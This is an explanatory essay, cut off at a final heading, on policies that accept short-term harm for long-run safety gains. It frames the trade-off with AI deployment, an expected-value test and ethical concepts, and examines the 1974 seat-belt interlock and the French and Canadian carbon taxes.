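# Accepting short-term harm for long-run safety gains in AI deployment policy

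## What the trade-off is and the terms needed to judge it

A government may want to keep people from building houses on a plain that floods every few years. It could forbid building, or it could announce that it will never put up levees there and that anyone who builds must bear the loss. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses a flood plain like this to show why governments find such promises hard to keep. Refusing the levees works only if the government is ready to let some houses flood, accepting the loss to those households in order to keep many more people out of danger.

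The trade-off is to accept short-term harm for the sake of a long-run safety gain. Short-term harm means injury, loss or forgone benefit that falls on people soon after a policy starts and that the policy's makers foresee. The long-run safety gain is the later reduction in harm that they hope to bring about. An accident that nobody expected is therefore not a trade-off, even if people learn from it. The trade-off is familiar from road safety and fuel taxation, and it now appears in arguments about how companies should release artificial intelligence (AI) and how far governments should restrain them. "Policy" therefore covers a company's decision to release a product as well as a law.

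### Four forms of the trade-off

A forcing policy imposes expense or inconvenience on people or firms to make them change their behaviour. For example, a government might require a device in every car, tax a fuel or ban a product. The burden starts as soon as the policy takes effect and is often small for each person, though a ban on something people depend on can hurt them badly.

A company can release a product it knows is imperfect, accepting some risk of harm, in order to improve it, because some faults appear only in real use. In AI, this is called iterative deployment. Developers release successive systems to the public and correct the faults that emerge. The harm is unintended and may not occur. The gain depends on the developer noticing the faults and fixing them.

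Someone who could prevent a harm can also let it happen so that others will react, as with the missing levees. In AI, the argument concerns the warning shot, a limited AI accident that leads people to act against a larger danger. The people who have to change are then mostly onlookers, such as legislators and rival firms, and the people who get hurt may have had no influence on the danger.

When a government or developer holds back a product so that researchers can make it safer, people who would have benefited from it go without in the meantime. The disputed cases involve frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People who lose by delay rarely know it, since a patient cannot identify a cure that slower research failed to find.

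Real policies mix these forms. Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT, for instance, put pressure on OpenAI and withheld a benefit from Italian users.

### A test in expected value

The simplest test uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Let H be the harm now and G the later gain, in the same unit. Let p be the chance that people change their behaviour as the policy's makers intend, and q the chance that the policy survives opposition for long enough to matter. The trade pays only if

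p × q × G > H

Suppose a policy will cause 10 deaths and would save 100 lives if it worked, and suppose people are as likely as not to respond to it, so that p = 0.5. If q is 0.3, the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15 lives, which is more than the 10 lost. If q is 0.1, the expected gain is 5 lives, which is fewer than the 10 lost. Only the public's tolerance for the policy differs between the two cases. The break-even point is q = 0.2. An analyst who left q out would calculate an expected gain of 50 lives for 10 lost and think the case for the policy overwhelming.

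The analysis should therefore include backlash, meaning public, political or legal opposition strong enough to weaken, reverse or discredit a policy, rather than leave it to be handled afterwards as a matter of presentation. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, begins with a model in which an AI developer gives up some usefulness for safety and picks the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. The model works if the people pressing for safety judge risk well and also choose the measures. When the pressure comes from regulators, staff or the public, the developer does what satisfies them, and whether a proposal is adopted may depend more on how easily outsiders can understand and verify it than on how much it improves safety. The essay offers reasoning but no data, and it concerns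 which measures companies adopt, not which ones last. But a measure that outsiders cannot understand will probably find few defenders once its drawbacks appear.

The inequality is only a rough test. Multiplying the two chances is correct only if p is the chance that behaviour changes given that the policy survives. Repeal is also seldom all or nothing, since an early repeal spares people part of H and habits they formed under the policy may outlast it. A failed policy can also make later ones harder to adopt. If failure in the example prevented a later measure that would have saved 10 lives, the 0.7 chance of failure would take 7 from the expected gain of 15, leaving 8, and the trade would no longer be worthwhile. Finally, the test compares the policy only with doing nothing, when a gentler policy might secure the same gain with less harm.

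In AI, people disagree most about G. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several AI ethicists objected, some because they thought the danger speculative. Ryan Calo and Mark Riedl argued that the warning gave too little weight to harms already under way, and Riedl added that money and attention for research are limited. Joanna Bryson saw the statement as an attempt to interfere with regulation. Attention to one kind of risk need not come at the expense of the other, just as a chemicals firm can guard against this year's spills while planning for the end of its carbon-heavy business. But the dispute still affects the trade-off, because the more likely people think an AI catastrophe is, the more present harm they may accept to prevent it. Those who think it far-fetched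 will put the expected gain from preventing it near zero and accept almost no present harm for its sake.

### What the sum leaves out

People who agree on all four numbers may still disagree about whether the harm is justified. Expected-value reasoning is impersonal. As the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* explains, it always allows a large enough advantage to one person to justify a disadvantage to another. The inequality leaves out who bears the harm, whether they agreed to it, and what part the harm plays in the plan. Moral philosophers have terms for these considerations, and economists have terms for two problems involving time.

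A harm is a means if the plan works only because the harm occurs, and a side effect if the plan would work without it. In the standard example, one pilot bombs civilians to break the enemy's will, and another bombs a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die nearby. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes a principle under which the second raid may be permissible although the first is not. Even then, the good must be in proportion to the harm, and on plausible versions of the doctrine the agent must also try to keep the harm small. A fuel tax changes behaviour through the cost that drivers feel, so that cost is a means. Delaying deployment would give researchers just as much time if nobody lost anything by it, so the lost benefit is a side effect. These labels need to be applied carefully, because Joshua Knobe's research found that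 people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it.

Holding someone under water is doing harm, and letting someone drown when you could pull them out is allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* separates this distinction from intention, because a person may deliberately let a child drown in order to inherit his fortune. It may also differ from the distinction between acting and not acting. An actor can ruin a performance by failing to turn up, and a benefactor can let a child starve by phoning a lawyer to cancel a payment, though philosophers dispute these examples. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think doing harm is no worse than allowing it, but most of their opponents think doing harm needs more justification. A government that taxes a fuel does something to drivers, while one that stands by during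 a preventable accident allows harm. A government that removes a protection it created is harder to classify.

Identified victims are known individuals whom a policy harms, and statistical victims are an expected number of people whom nobody can name. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public would send a flood of small donations for a six-year-old girl who needed an operation, but would hardly react to news that a few more hospital patients would die without a new sales tax. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, tested four possible causes: vivid detail, the certainty of the death, the share of the endangered group that rescuers can save, and the fact that the decision comes after the dangerous event. Their two studies pointed to the share as the most important. When a child is trapped in a well, for example, the endangered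 group is one person, so a rescue saves all of it. Scholars disagree over whether the preference for identified victims is irrational or humane. Its effect on q is easier to predict, because short-term harm tends to fall on identified people while the long-run gain remains statistical. Jenni and Loewenstein give the example of the North American Free Trade Agreement, whose opponents could point to particular workers who would lose their jobs, while its supporters could point only to jobs that unknown people would presumably get.

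Consent is a person's agreement to bear a harm or a risk, and it can make permissible what would otherwise wrong that person. A boxer who enters the ring, for example, waives the right not to be struck (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*). Public policy seldom obtains such clear consent. A passenger in a self-driving car has agreed to some risk, but the cyclist in the next lane has not. Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, considered letting people override some rights without consent if they compensated the victim, but nobody can compensate a person for being killed. Requiring everyone's consent to every risk is also unworkable, because almost anything one person does endangers somebody else a little. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, reports that many philosophers accept a right not to have others expose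 us to risk, but that attempts to define this right precisely run into notorious puzzles.

A side constraint is a limit on what anyone may do to people, and it holds even when breaking it would produce a better total outcome. Nozick treats the right not to be killed as such a constraint. If the only way to stop a murderer from killing three people is to kill a fourth person who threatens nobody, one may not do it, even though fewer people would die. The constraint rules out the option before harms and gains are compared. It cannot be represented as a very large H in the inequality, because a large enough G would outweigh any H. Nozick left room for a possible exception where keeping to the constraint would mean catastrophe, and some of the larger claims about AI, if true, fall within that exception.

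Discounting gives a benefit less weight the later it comes. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, defines the discount factor for a date as the amount of consumption society should be willing to give up today for one more unit at that date. In the example with q at 0.3, multiplying G by any factor below two thirds brings the expected gain under 10 lives and reverses the verdict. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the factor falls below two thirds after about fourteen years. Whether lives should count for less because they come later is a moral question, separate from the one about consumption. Parfit (1981), in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, argued that such discounting has no justification, and on his view the factor for lives is 1. Because p and q already include doubt about whether the gain will arrive at all, discounting for that doubt would count it twice.

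Time inconsistency is the tendency to abandon a policy once its harms arrive, even though it looked best when it was adopted. Refusing to build levees is the best plan while a flood plain is empty, but once families live there, protecting them is better, even for a government that cares only about its citizens' welfare. People foresee this and build houses there, and the army engineers then build the dams and levees. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) traces the problem to the order of events. People decide where to live partly based on what they expect the government to do later. By the time the government acts, they have already decided, so it has no reason to consider how its policy affects that decision. A government that cannot bind itself in advance ends up with a worse result by its own standards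 than one that can.

So q can be low even without a backlash, because the policymakers themselves may relent. A low q also lowers p, since people who expect a policy to lapse have little reason to change their behavior. If that expectation cut p from 0.5 to 0.2 in the example, a policy with q at 0.3 would have an expected gain of 6 lives and would fail the test. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should rely more on rules and less on deciding afresh each time. On the flood plain, the rule could be a law against building, which would keep people off the land without leaving anyone's house unprotected from floods.

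## The seat-belt ignition interlock of 1974

From 15 August 1973, an ignition interlock kept new American cars from starting until the people in front had pulled out or fastened their seat belts. The requirement was a very pure form of forcing policy. It imposed a small nuisance on drivers every time they started the car and was meant to help more of them survive a crash. Congress abolished it fourteen months later.

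### Why the regulator chose it

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for cars in the United States, where about 57,000 people died in traffic in 1972. A survey it commissioned, *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975), cites an estimate that seat belts could have saved between 10,000 and 15,000 of them. In cars built before the 1972 model year, only about a fifth of occupants used the lap belts they had, and one in twenty used the shoulder belts.

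NHTSA's first remedy was a reminder light and buzzer that, in most cars built from January 1972, came on for at least a minute if the driver put the car in gear while someone in front was unbelted. Drivers soon learned to silence the buzzer for good by buckling the belt and tucking it behind the seat, or by knotting it so that it could not retract. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of belt technology for the US National Academies, an early comparison of privately owned cars with and without the buzzer found no significant difference in belt use.

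The interlock defeated both tricks by checking the order of events. A sensor detected when someone was in the seat, and the starter worked only if that person then latched the belt or pulled it out more than four inches. A belt still buckled from the last trip did not count. If anyone unfastened a belt on the road, a buzzer sounded. The 1974 cars also had a new type of belt that permanently joined the lap and shoulder parts and let the wearer lean forward in normal driving.

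NHTSA would have preferred a system that required no effort from drivers. It had already ordered carmakers to provide automatic protection for front-seat occupants from August 1973, which in practice meant air bags, and the makers had protested that they could not be ready. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) describes what followed. Albaum, an insurance executive, had sat on the board of an institute that campaigned for air bags and does not claim to be neutral, but this part of his history relies on White House memos and court testimony. In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of the Ford Motor Company complained to President Nixon about the cost of safety rules. Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon told him to have the air-bag rules stopped. That October NHTSA postponed the automatic requirement until August 1975 and let makers fit interlocks in the meantime.

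Ford had been promoting the interlock, in newspaper advertisements and in submissions to NHTSA, as a cheaper alternative to the air bag. The head of NHTSA later explained that adopting it let the agency grant the delay while taking a step that seemed likely to raise belt use. Transportation Secretary John Volpe told the White House that Ford and Chrysler hoped to prove that belts with interlocks prevented as many deaths as automatic protection, and that they expected the air-bag requirement to disappear eventually. Albaum found no direct evidence that the White House suggested the interlock, and Peugeot, Renault and others had proposed it to NHTSA in 1970.

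NHTSA had no research on the interlock's effectiveness when it made this decision. It later paid for one comparison, which used rental cars and was reported in April 1973, four months before the rule took effect. Drivers wore belts on 23 per cent of trips in cars with no reminder, 51 and 49 per cent in cars with two kinds of buzzer system, and 56 per cent in cars with the interlock. The interlock's small advantage over the buzzers was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. People seldom tamper with a car they have rented for a few days, so the devices probably raised belt use more in the trial than they would in drivers' own cars.

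### What happened to belt use

The interlock increased seat-belt use. Robertson (1975), in *Safety belt use in automobiles with starter-interlock and buzzer-light reminder systems*, compared cars of different model years at 138 sites in and around six cities, from Los Angeles to the New Jersey suburbs of New York. Westefeld and Phillips had observers at intersections in 19 metropolitan areas record the licence numbers of stopped cars and whether the driver and front passenger were wearing belts. They used state records to confirm each car's model year and to help interviewers find the owner's telephone number. The two studies had similar results.

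| Cars observed | Lap and shoulder belts | Lap belt only | Any belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 models with interlock (Robertson) | 48% | 11% | 59% |
| 1973 models with buzzer (Robertson) | 7% | 21% | 28% |
| 1974 models with interlock (Westefeld and Phillips, October 1974) | 41% | 10% | 51% |
| 1973 models with buzzer (Westefeld and Phillips, October 1974) | 5% | 23% | 28% |

Roughly twice as many people wore a belt in the interlock cars, and the difference was far larger for the shoulder belt. The new one-piece belt explains some of this, since anyone who fastened it properly was wearing both the lap and shoulder parts. Neither count shows how much of the difference was due to the belt and how much to the interlock. But the interlock did get some people to wear belts when earlier efforts had failed. Among drivers who said they did not normally wear a belt in an older car, 52 per cent said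 they wore one in their 1974 model.

The interlock's effect on belt use faded quickly. In February 1974, Westefeld and Phillips found 76 per cent of front-seat occupants in 1974 models wearing some kind of belt, compared with 27 per cent in 1973 models. By October the figure for the newer cars had fallen to 51 per cent, while the figure for the older cars had barely changed. The gap shrank from 49 percentage points to 23 in eight months, while the rule was still in force.

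Owners defeated many of the interlocks themselves. In telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 models, a third said that someone had disabled the interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13 per cent said they left it working but bypassed it, for example by buckling the belt behind their backs or hooking it to the door handle. Of those who had had the car for up to six months, 30 per cent reported a disabled interlock, compared with 40 per cent of those who had had it for 15 to 18 months. Nearly a quarter of drivers had not disabled the device but said they would like to, and nine in ten of these had never got around to it.

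The regulator had little control over any of this. In February 1974 Richard Dyson, a lawyer at NHTSA, reminded a congressman in *FMVSS Interpretation* (1974) that the safety standard applied only to new vehicles. The same month, a man in New Jersey complained to his congressman about a firm that was writing to owners of 1974 cars to offer a way around the interlock. In his letter, published by NHTSA (1974), he called the rules "good laws" and asked the congressman to forward his protest to the proper watchdog agency.

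### The faults

Even people who were willing to buckle up had reason to be annoyed. The interlock required a fastened belt even to warm up the engine or move the car a few feet up the drive. Of the drivers Westefeld and Phillips interviewed, 19 per cent had had a malfunction, and 9 per cent had found that the car would not start even with the belt fastened. About half of those with a malfunction were still driving with it unrepaired. Only 31 per cent of the drivers interviewed called the shoulder harness comfortable, and 43 per cent had received no instructions on how to use the system.

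These complaints bear on whether the harm was a means or a side effect. The plan depended on stranding drivers who refused to wear a belt, so that harm was a means. Stranding drivers who had already fastened their belts was a side effect, which better engineering could have reduced without giving up any safety, and it fell on people who were doing what the government wanted.

Drivers who found the belts uncomfortable wore them less. Westefeld and Phillips scored drivers on five complaints, such as a shoulder belt that rubbed the neck. Of drivers with no complaints, 72 per cent said they wore both belts, compared with 7 per cent of those with three or more. But the score partly measured non-use, since two of the five complaints were about having bypassed the interlock or worn the harness wrongly because of discomfort. People who dislike belts may also be more likely to call them uncomfortable.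 The differences between makes are stronger evidence. All makers had to meet the same federal standard, but observers saw both belts in use in 62 per cent of foreign cars and 38 per cent of Chryslers. Chrysler owners complained much more often than other owners that the lap belt locked or came up short as they pulled it out. Buyers of different makes may also have had different habits, but the quality of the equipment probably mattered.

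NHTSA adopted the interlock option in February 1972, about eighteen months before the first cars with it went on sale. The Transportation Research Board concludes that the government introduced the device without adequate field trials and that the public was largely unprepared for it. The rental-car trial had raised the possibility that a gentler device, a buzzer that owners could not silence by knotting the belt, would work almost as well as the interlock. If so, NHTSA might have achieved most of the gain with less trouble, but nobody had tested this in private cars when the rule took effect.

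### How Congress repealed it

In August 1974, House members "impressed by the volume and vehemence" of mail from motorists voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, as Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported. Louis Wyman, a congressman from New Hampshire, led the campaign, which also sought to remove the buzzer and keep only a warning light on the dashboard. The House gave final approval to a compromise with the Senate in October, and Time (1974) joked that future historians would be amazed at how much fury a buzzing sound could cause.

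The U.S. *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* became law on 27 October. They barred federal standards from requiring, or accepting as a way of complying, either an interlock or a buzzer that sounded outside the first eight seconds after the driver turned the key. Carmakers could still install interlocks voluntarily. The law also gave Congress sixty days to veto any future standard that made air bags compulsory.

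Another provision barred dealers and garages from removing federally required safety equipment but exempted interlocks and belt buzzers. Owners of cars already on the road who could not disconnect the interlock themselves could now pay a mechanic to do it.

President Ford (1974), in *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments*, praised the aim of the interlock but called it "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual". He urged Americans to wear their belts anyway. His officials were less enthusiastic about the change. In a letter in *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974), a White House file of advice on whether he should sign, the Transportation Department recommended approval because it thought the section on belts and air bags was the best compromise it could get. The National Transportation Safety Board disliked that section and referred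 to a "loss of safety benefit", but judged that the rest of the bill made up for it.

The board put no figure on the loss, and any figure would depend heavily on a guess about how belt use would have changed had the rule stayed. An estimate based on the 23-point gap of October 1974 could be too high, because the gap was still closing when Congress acted, and later evidence suggests that it kept closing in the cars that had the device. An NHTSA survey made once 1976 models were on the road, reported in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, found belt use of 29.2 per cent in 1974 models and 21.1 per cent in 1976 models, a gap of about eight points. On the other hand, a lasting rule would have put a working interlock into each year's new cars, and makers might have fixed the worst faults.

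### Coercion, bad design and the carmakers

One explanation of the repeal is that Americans would not let the government force them to protect themselves. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative campaigner, made this case in *Auto Seat Belts*. She thought the warning light harmless and probably helpful, and the buzzer obnoxious, but she objected most to the government stopping her from starting her own car. She argued that people who leave off their belts endanger only themselves, unlike drunk drivers, who kill people in other cars. Some who complied seem to have felt the same way. Of the drivers who told Westefeld and Phillips that they usually wore both belts, 41 per cent still had an unfavourable impression of the interlock.

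However, drivers who had bypassed the device gave mostly practical reasons. Of all the drivers interviewed, 12 per cent had bypassed it because it was inconvenient, 12 per cent because the belt was uncomfortable and 11 per cent because they made short trips. Only 5 per cent had done so because they were opposed on principle, although another 10 per cent expressed a generally negative attitude and 8 per cent disliked feeling trapped. These answers are fairly good evidence about why people bypassed the device but poorer evidence about the letters to Congress, since people who write to a politician may well care more about principle than people who disconnect a wire.

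Some critics blame the car industry for the revolt against the interlock. Carmakers did gain from the new law, but mainly because it obstructed air bags. The House version would have let the government require air bags only as an optional extra, and Time noted that few members seemed to realise this during the debate. The November 1974 article *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* in Automotive Fleet also treated the ban on interlocks and the fight over compulsory air bags as one issue. By then the interlock had already won carmakers a two-year delay, the purpose Albaum describes, so they had little reason to defend it. None of this shows that they organised the revolt. Among drivers, 59 per cent viewed the device unfavourably and only 36 per cent favourably, so Congress could tell it was unpopular without hearing from lobbyists.

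The design problems and the coercion probably made each other worse. When a fault in the belt, sensor or wiring keeps a car from starting, a driver who is late for work is likely to blame the government's rule as well as the faulty part. In the inequality p × q × G > H, the faults both raised H and lowered p. They then lowered q, because drivers who had disabled the interlock got no protection from it and lost nothing when Congress repealed the rule.

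### Belt laws and the return of the interlock

The eight-second reminder that replaced the interlock barely raised belt use. NHTSA fitted 818 rental cars with various warning systems and had observers watch drivers leave the Phoenix airport. Belt use was 13.1 per cent with the new reminder and 12.8 per cent with no reminder. The most effective system in the trial added a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up and a check that the driver had sat down before buckling. The Transportation Research Board found no scientific basis for the choice of eight seconds. The limit remained in force until 2012, when Congress lifted it but kept the ban on compulsory interlocks.

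NHTSA went back to automatic protection, and at first the public seemed to agree. In a 1978 national survey, respondents preferred it by two to one over policies that would force people to wear belts, whether by an interlock or by fines. Fines, however, eventually raised belt use. In 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered automatic protection in stages. The government might drop the requirement if, by April 1989, two-thirds of Americans lived in states whose belt laws met its terms. Carmakers, who had once promoted the interlock as an alternative to air bags, now paid for a huge campaign for belt laws. The campaign missed the target, and carmakers had to fit automatic protection anyway. But by 1992 state belt laws covered 93 per cent of the population, and observed belt use, which had been in the teens during the 1970s, reached 75 per cent in 2002.

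So Americans did come to accept compulsion, but in a different form. A belt law does not stop the car from starting, and it punishes only drivers whom the police catch. Many states softened their laws further by letting officers fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence. That leniency reduced compliance. In 2002 belt use was 80 per cent in states where police could stop a driver for the belt alone and 69 per cent elsewhere. States could also strengthen their laws gradually as belts became more comfortable and familiar, whereas the interlock had applied in full to every new car at once.

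Nearly thirty years after the repeal, the Transportation Research Board found that NHTSA and the carmakers were still wary of any technology the public might find too intrusive. Researchers have nonetheless returned to the idea. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety recruited 32 people in Maryland whom police had recently cited for not wearing a seat belt, to compare an audible reminder with a device that kept the car out of gear until its occupants buckled up. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, the institute concluded that such a device could raise belt use if it were reintroduced. The trial was small and, as in 1973, the volunteers were not driving their own cars.

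Congress, meanwhile, directed the Transportation Department in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 to require technology in new passenger cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits the car's operation. The department missed the act's November 2024 deadline for a final rule. Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", and in 2023 the House rejected an amendment by Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky to deny it funding.

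Schlafly's argument about belts does not apply here because drunk drivers kill people in other cars, as she pointed out. The act also calls for detection that requires no action from the driver, so a sober person should never notice it. Errors are the greater danger. If the system wrongly stopped a sober driver once in every 10,000 starts, then at ten million starts a day it would strand 1,000 people daily, and they would have good reason to complain to Congress.

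## Fuel taxes in France and Canada

A carbon charge is a gentler forcing policy than the interlock. It raises the price of every litre of fuel without stopping anyone from driving, so over the years people drive less, buy more efficient cars and change how they heat their homes. The short-term harm is the money households lose before they adapt. The long-run safety gain is less damage from climate change, most of which would otherwise fall on people in other countries and later decades.

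### What a household pays

*Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (Douenne and Fabre, 2020) estimates that a charge of €50 per tonne of carbon dioxide would raise French prices by about 11 cents per litre for petrol and about 13 per cent for natural gas. A couple who burn 1,000 litres of petrol a year and spend €600 on gas for heating would pay €110 more for petrol and €78 more for gas, or €188 in all. If the government divided the revenue equally among adults, each would receive about €110 a year, leaving the couple €32 better off. If they drove twice as far, they would pay €298 more and end up €78 worse off.

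Economists call this arrangement tax and dividend. The payment stays the same however much fuel the couple buy, so they still save the extra 11 cents on each litre they don't buy. The charge can therefore change behaviour without making the average household poorer.

People cut their fuel use only slightly at first. Douenne and Fabre assumed that a 10 per cent rise in the price of motor fuel cuts consumption by 4 per cent in the short run, and that the same rise in heating costs cuts heating use by 2 per cent. If petrol costs €1.50 a litre, an extra 11 cents is about 7 per cent, and the couple would use roughly 30 litres less a year. Douenne and Fabre estimated that French emissions would fall by 5.7 million tonnes a year, which is 0.8 per cent of the national total and 0.01 per cent of the world's. Larger savings come only when people replace their cars and boilers, and a buyer who expects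 the government to drop the charge has less reason to choose an efficient model.

### France's planned increases

France introduced its carbon component in 2014 at €7 per tonne. I4CE's *La Contribution Climat Energie en France* (2022) explains that the component is a way of calculating existing fuel taxes, not a separate tax, and that the government chose this form so that it could exempt some sectors. The rate was €30.50 in 2017 and €44.60 in 2018. The 2018 budget planned further rises to €55 in 2019, €65.40 in 2020, €75.80 in 2021 and €86.20 in 2022. Rossi, a member of parliament, proposed writing these figures into the country's energy transition law in *Amendement n° I-CD29*.

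Drivers of diesel cars faced a second increase because the same budget was bringing the tax on diesel closer to the tax on petrol, as Luche (2017) noted in a report for a Senate committee. The carbon component alone was to rise by €10.40 per tonne in 2019, according to a briefing by the research group Chaire Économie du Climat (2018). The energy information site Connaissance des Énergies equates the full €44.60 per tonne with between 12.5 and 14 cents a litre, so the planned rise was about 3 cents a litre. This was a small increase, but it would have followed a larger one the year before and come when fuel was already expensive.

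A petition against petrol prices drew mass support in November 2018. Hundreds of thousands of people then put on the fluorescent vests that French drivers carry, occupied roundabouts and toll stations every day, and marched in Paris on Saturdays. The government first announced a moratorium. The environment minister, François de Rugy, quoted by the tax news site LégiFiscal, then said that the increases were cancelled for 2019. By the end of 2018 the government had abandoned planned increases that it had itself made steeper, a case of time inconsistency as well as backlash. It kept the tax but froze the rate at €44.60.

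### What people believed about rebates

In February and March 2019, Douenne and Fabre surveyed 3,002 people in France about a proposed tax of €50 per tonne of CO2 on motor fuel and heating, with €110 a year paid to every adult. The sample matched the French population in sex, age, education, occupation, region and size of town. Ten per cent of respondents approved of the proposal and 70 per cent disapproved.

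Official household spending data implied that 70 per cent of households would gain money from this policy. Only 14 per cent of respondents thought that theirs would, 22 per cent expected no difference, and the rest expected to lose. Adjusted for household size, the average loss respondents expected was €89 a year, whereas the data implied an average gain of €24. Poorer households would have gained most, but only 19 per cent of respondents thought the policy would benefit poorer households. Just 17 per cent thought it would reduce pollution and fight climate change.

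The researchers then told two-thirds of the respondents whether a household with their heating and mileage would gain or lose, adding that such predictions are right in five cases out of six. Only 12 per cent of those who had wrongly expected to lose accepted that they would gain, whereas 82 per cent of those who had wrongly expected to gain accepted that they would lose. The second group was small, so its true figure could be anywhere from 65 to 91 per cent, still far above 12 per cent. Telling people that the policy would favour poorer households had no overall effect on whether they believed this. Mentioning that scientists agree that carbon taxes are effective raised belief in their effectiveness by about five percentage points.

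Some respondents might have judged their own finances more accurately than the researchers' formula. To check, Douenne and Fabre looked separately at people with large predicted gains or losses, for whom the formula was right 99 per cent of the time, and found the same pattern. They concluded that many people were protecting an opinion they already held. Members of the yellow-vest movement were 20 percentage points more likely than its opponents to be badly wrong about their own gain or loss. The published version, *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), more cautiously describes the results as consistent with distrust, uncertainty or motivated reasoning.

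Respondents who distrusted the government could have given these answers without any mistake in reasoning. The survey said the government was studying the proposal, so a respondent who doubted that the €110 would ever be paid could reasonably expect a loss, whatever the household data implied. The survey also took place at a bad time for the tax. In a later summary, Douenne and Fabre report that about half the French public accepted an unspecified rise in the carbon tax both before and after the protests.

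### Canada's charge and rebate

Canada had introduced a rebate of this kind. From 2019 the federal government charged producers and importers of fossil fuels, who passed the cost on to drivers and households. The charge began at C$20 per tonne and was meant to rise in steps, according to *Canada's Carbon Markets In Transition*, published on the legal news site Mondaq. By 2025 it applied in eight of the ten provinces and two of the three territories.

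The money went back to residents through the Canada Carbon Rebate. The Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025) lists the last payments, which for a family of four ranged from C$220 in Nova Scotia to C$456 in Alberta. People in small and rural communities received 20 per cent more. Small businesses, farmers and Indigenous governments received separate shares of the revenue.

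The rebate depended on the province, the size of the family and whether it lived in a rural area. It did not depend on how much fuel the family bought, so among families that received the same rebate, light users did better than heavy users. But comparing fuel bills with rebates only partly shows who gained, because a carbon charge can also affect wages and the prices of other goods.

The effect on emissions is harder to establish. When the government announced the end of the consumer charge, it gave no figure for the emissions the charge had prevented. It cited independent estimates that industrial carbon pricing contributes more than any other policy to Canada's climate targets. The consumer charge also lasted only six years, and many families would not have replaced a car or furnace in that time.

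The Canadian government set the consumer carbon charge to zero from 1 April 2025 and began sending out the final rebates on 22 April. In May it proposed to repeal the charge permanently (Government of Canada, *Removing the consumer carbon price from Canadian law*, 2025). Removing the charge made fuel cheaper for everyone, but families that had been receiving more in rebates than they paid in charges were worse off.

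Industrial carbon pricing stayed in place, but it has weakened too. It requires large emitters to pay when they exceed an emissions standard for their output, so companies and provinces notice the price but most voters never see the bill. In May 2026, the government cut the planned 2030 price from C$170 per tonne to C$115. Alberta had already changed its own scheme in ways that sent the market price of its credits as low as C$17, according to Global News' *Feds didn’t push carbon price backstop in Alberta in show of co-operation* (2026).

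The federal government then agreed with Alberta to raise that market price to C$130 by 2040. The Canadian Press' *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada's emissions* (2026) reported that the Canadian Climate Institute, a research body, had concluded the deal would do little to cut emissions. Michael Bernstein, who heads the climate policy group Clean Prosperity, told Global News that the deal was modest progress because he had never expected the stricter plan to work in practice.

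### Why people objected

Some of the opposition came from people who really were losing money. The yellow vests were protesting against a tax without an equal rebate. The survey asked about a different tax, so it does not show that they had misunderstood the one they opposed. The carbon component raised €5.4 billion in 2017. Part of the revenue from fuel taxes paid for renewable energy, but Douenne and Fabre say that the growing carbon revenue went mostly into the general budget. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on energy, so a tax of this kind burdens them most. Saujot, Berghmans and Chancel (2019), in *Après le gel de la taxe carbone*, a briefing from a French policy institute, also point to tight household budgets and a lack of low-carbon transport.

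Rebates reduce these losses, but some households would still lose money. France's Council of Economic Analysis, which advises the government, proposed larger payments to poorer households, so that the poorest tenth would gain about €200 a year. Under that proposal, 14 per cent of the poorer half would still lose because they use a lot of fuel, according to BSI Economics' *French opinions on climate policies*. A rural commuter with no bus service could easily be one of them. In a separate article, Douenne writes that such differences between households raise doubts about the fairness and political prospects of tax and dividend. However, real losses cannot explain why nearly two-thirds of respondents expected to lose from a policy under which 70 per cent of households would gain.

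Distrust explains more of that gap. Respondents believed the researchers' bad news about the tax but not the good news, which suggests that they thought experts were biased in favour of it. If they had merely thought the researchers incompetent, they would have ignored both. But distrust of government does not explain everything either. The same respondents strongly supported public investment in climate measures and preferred subsidies and regulations to taxes, although the same government would have run all of these.

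The visibility of the cost may explain this preference. Douenne and Fabre suggest that people favour policies whose costs are hard to see, even when those policies cost more per tonne of carbon saved. Drivers see the price of petrol every time they fill up, but rebates arrive only occasionally, and nobody can point to a flood that the tax prevented. Canada, too, dropped the charge that voters paid at the pump.

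French respondents estimated fairly accurately how far people cut their use of motor fuel when the price rises, so their doubts about the tax's effectiveness were not simply ignorance. They may have expected drivers to respond but thought that one country's response would make little difference to the climate. That is a reasonable view of France acting alone, given a reduction of 0.01 per cent in world emissions. The case for the tax depends on many countries adopting one.

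### Whether compensation helps

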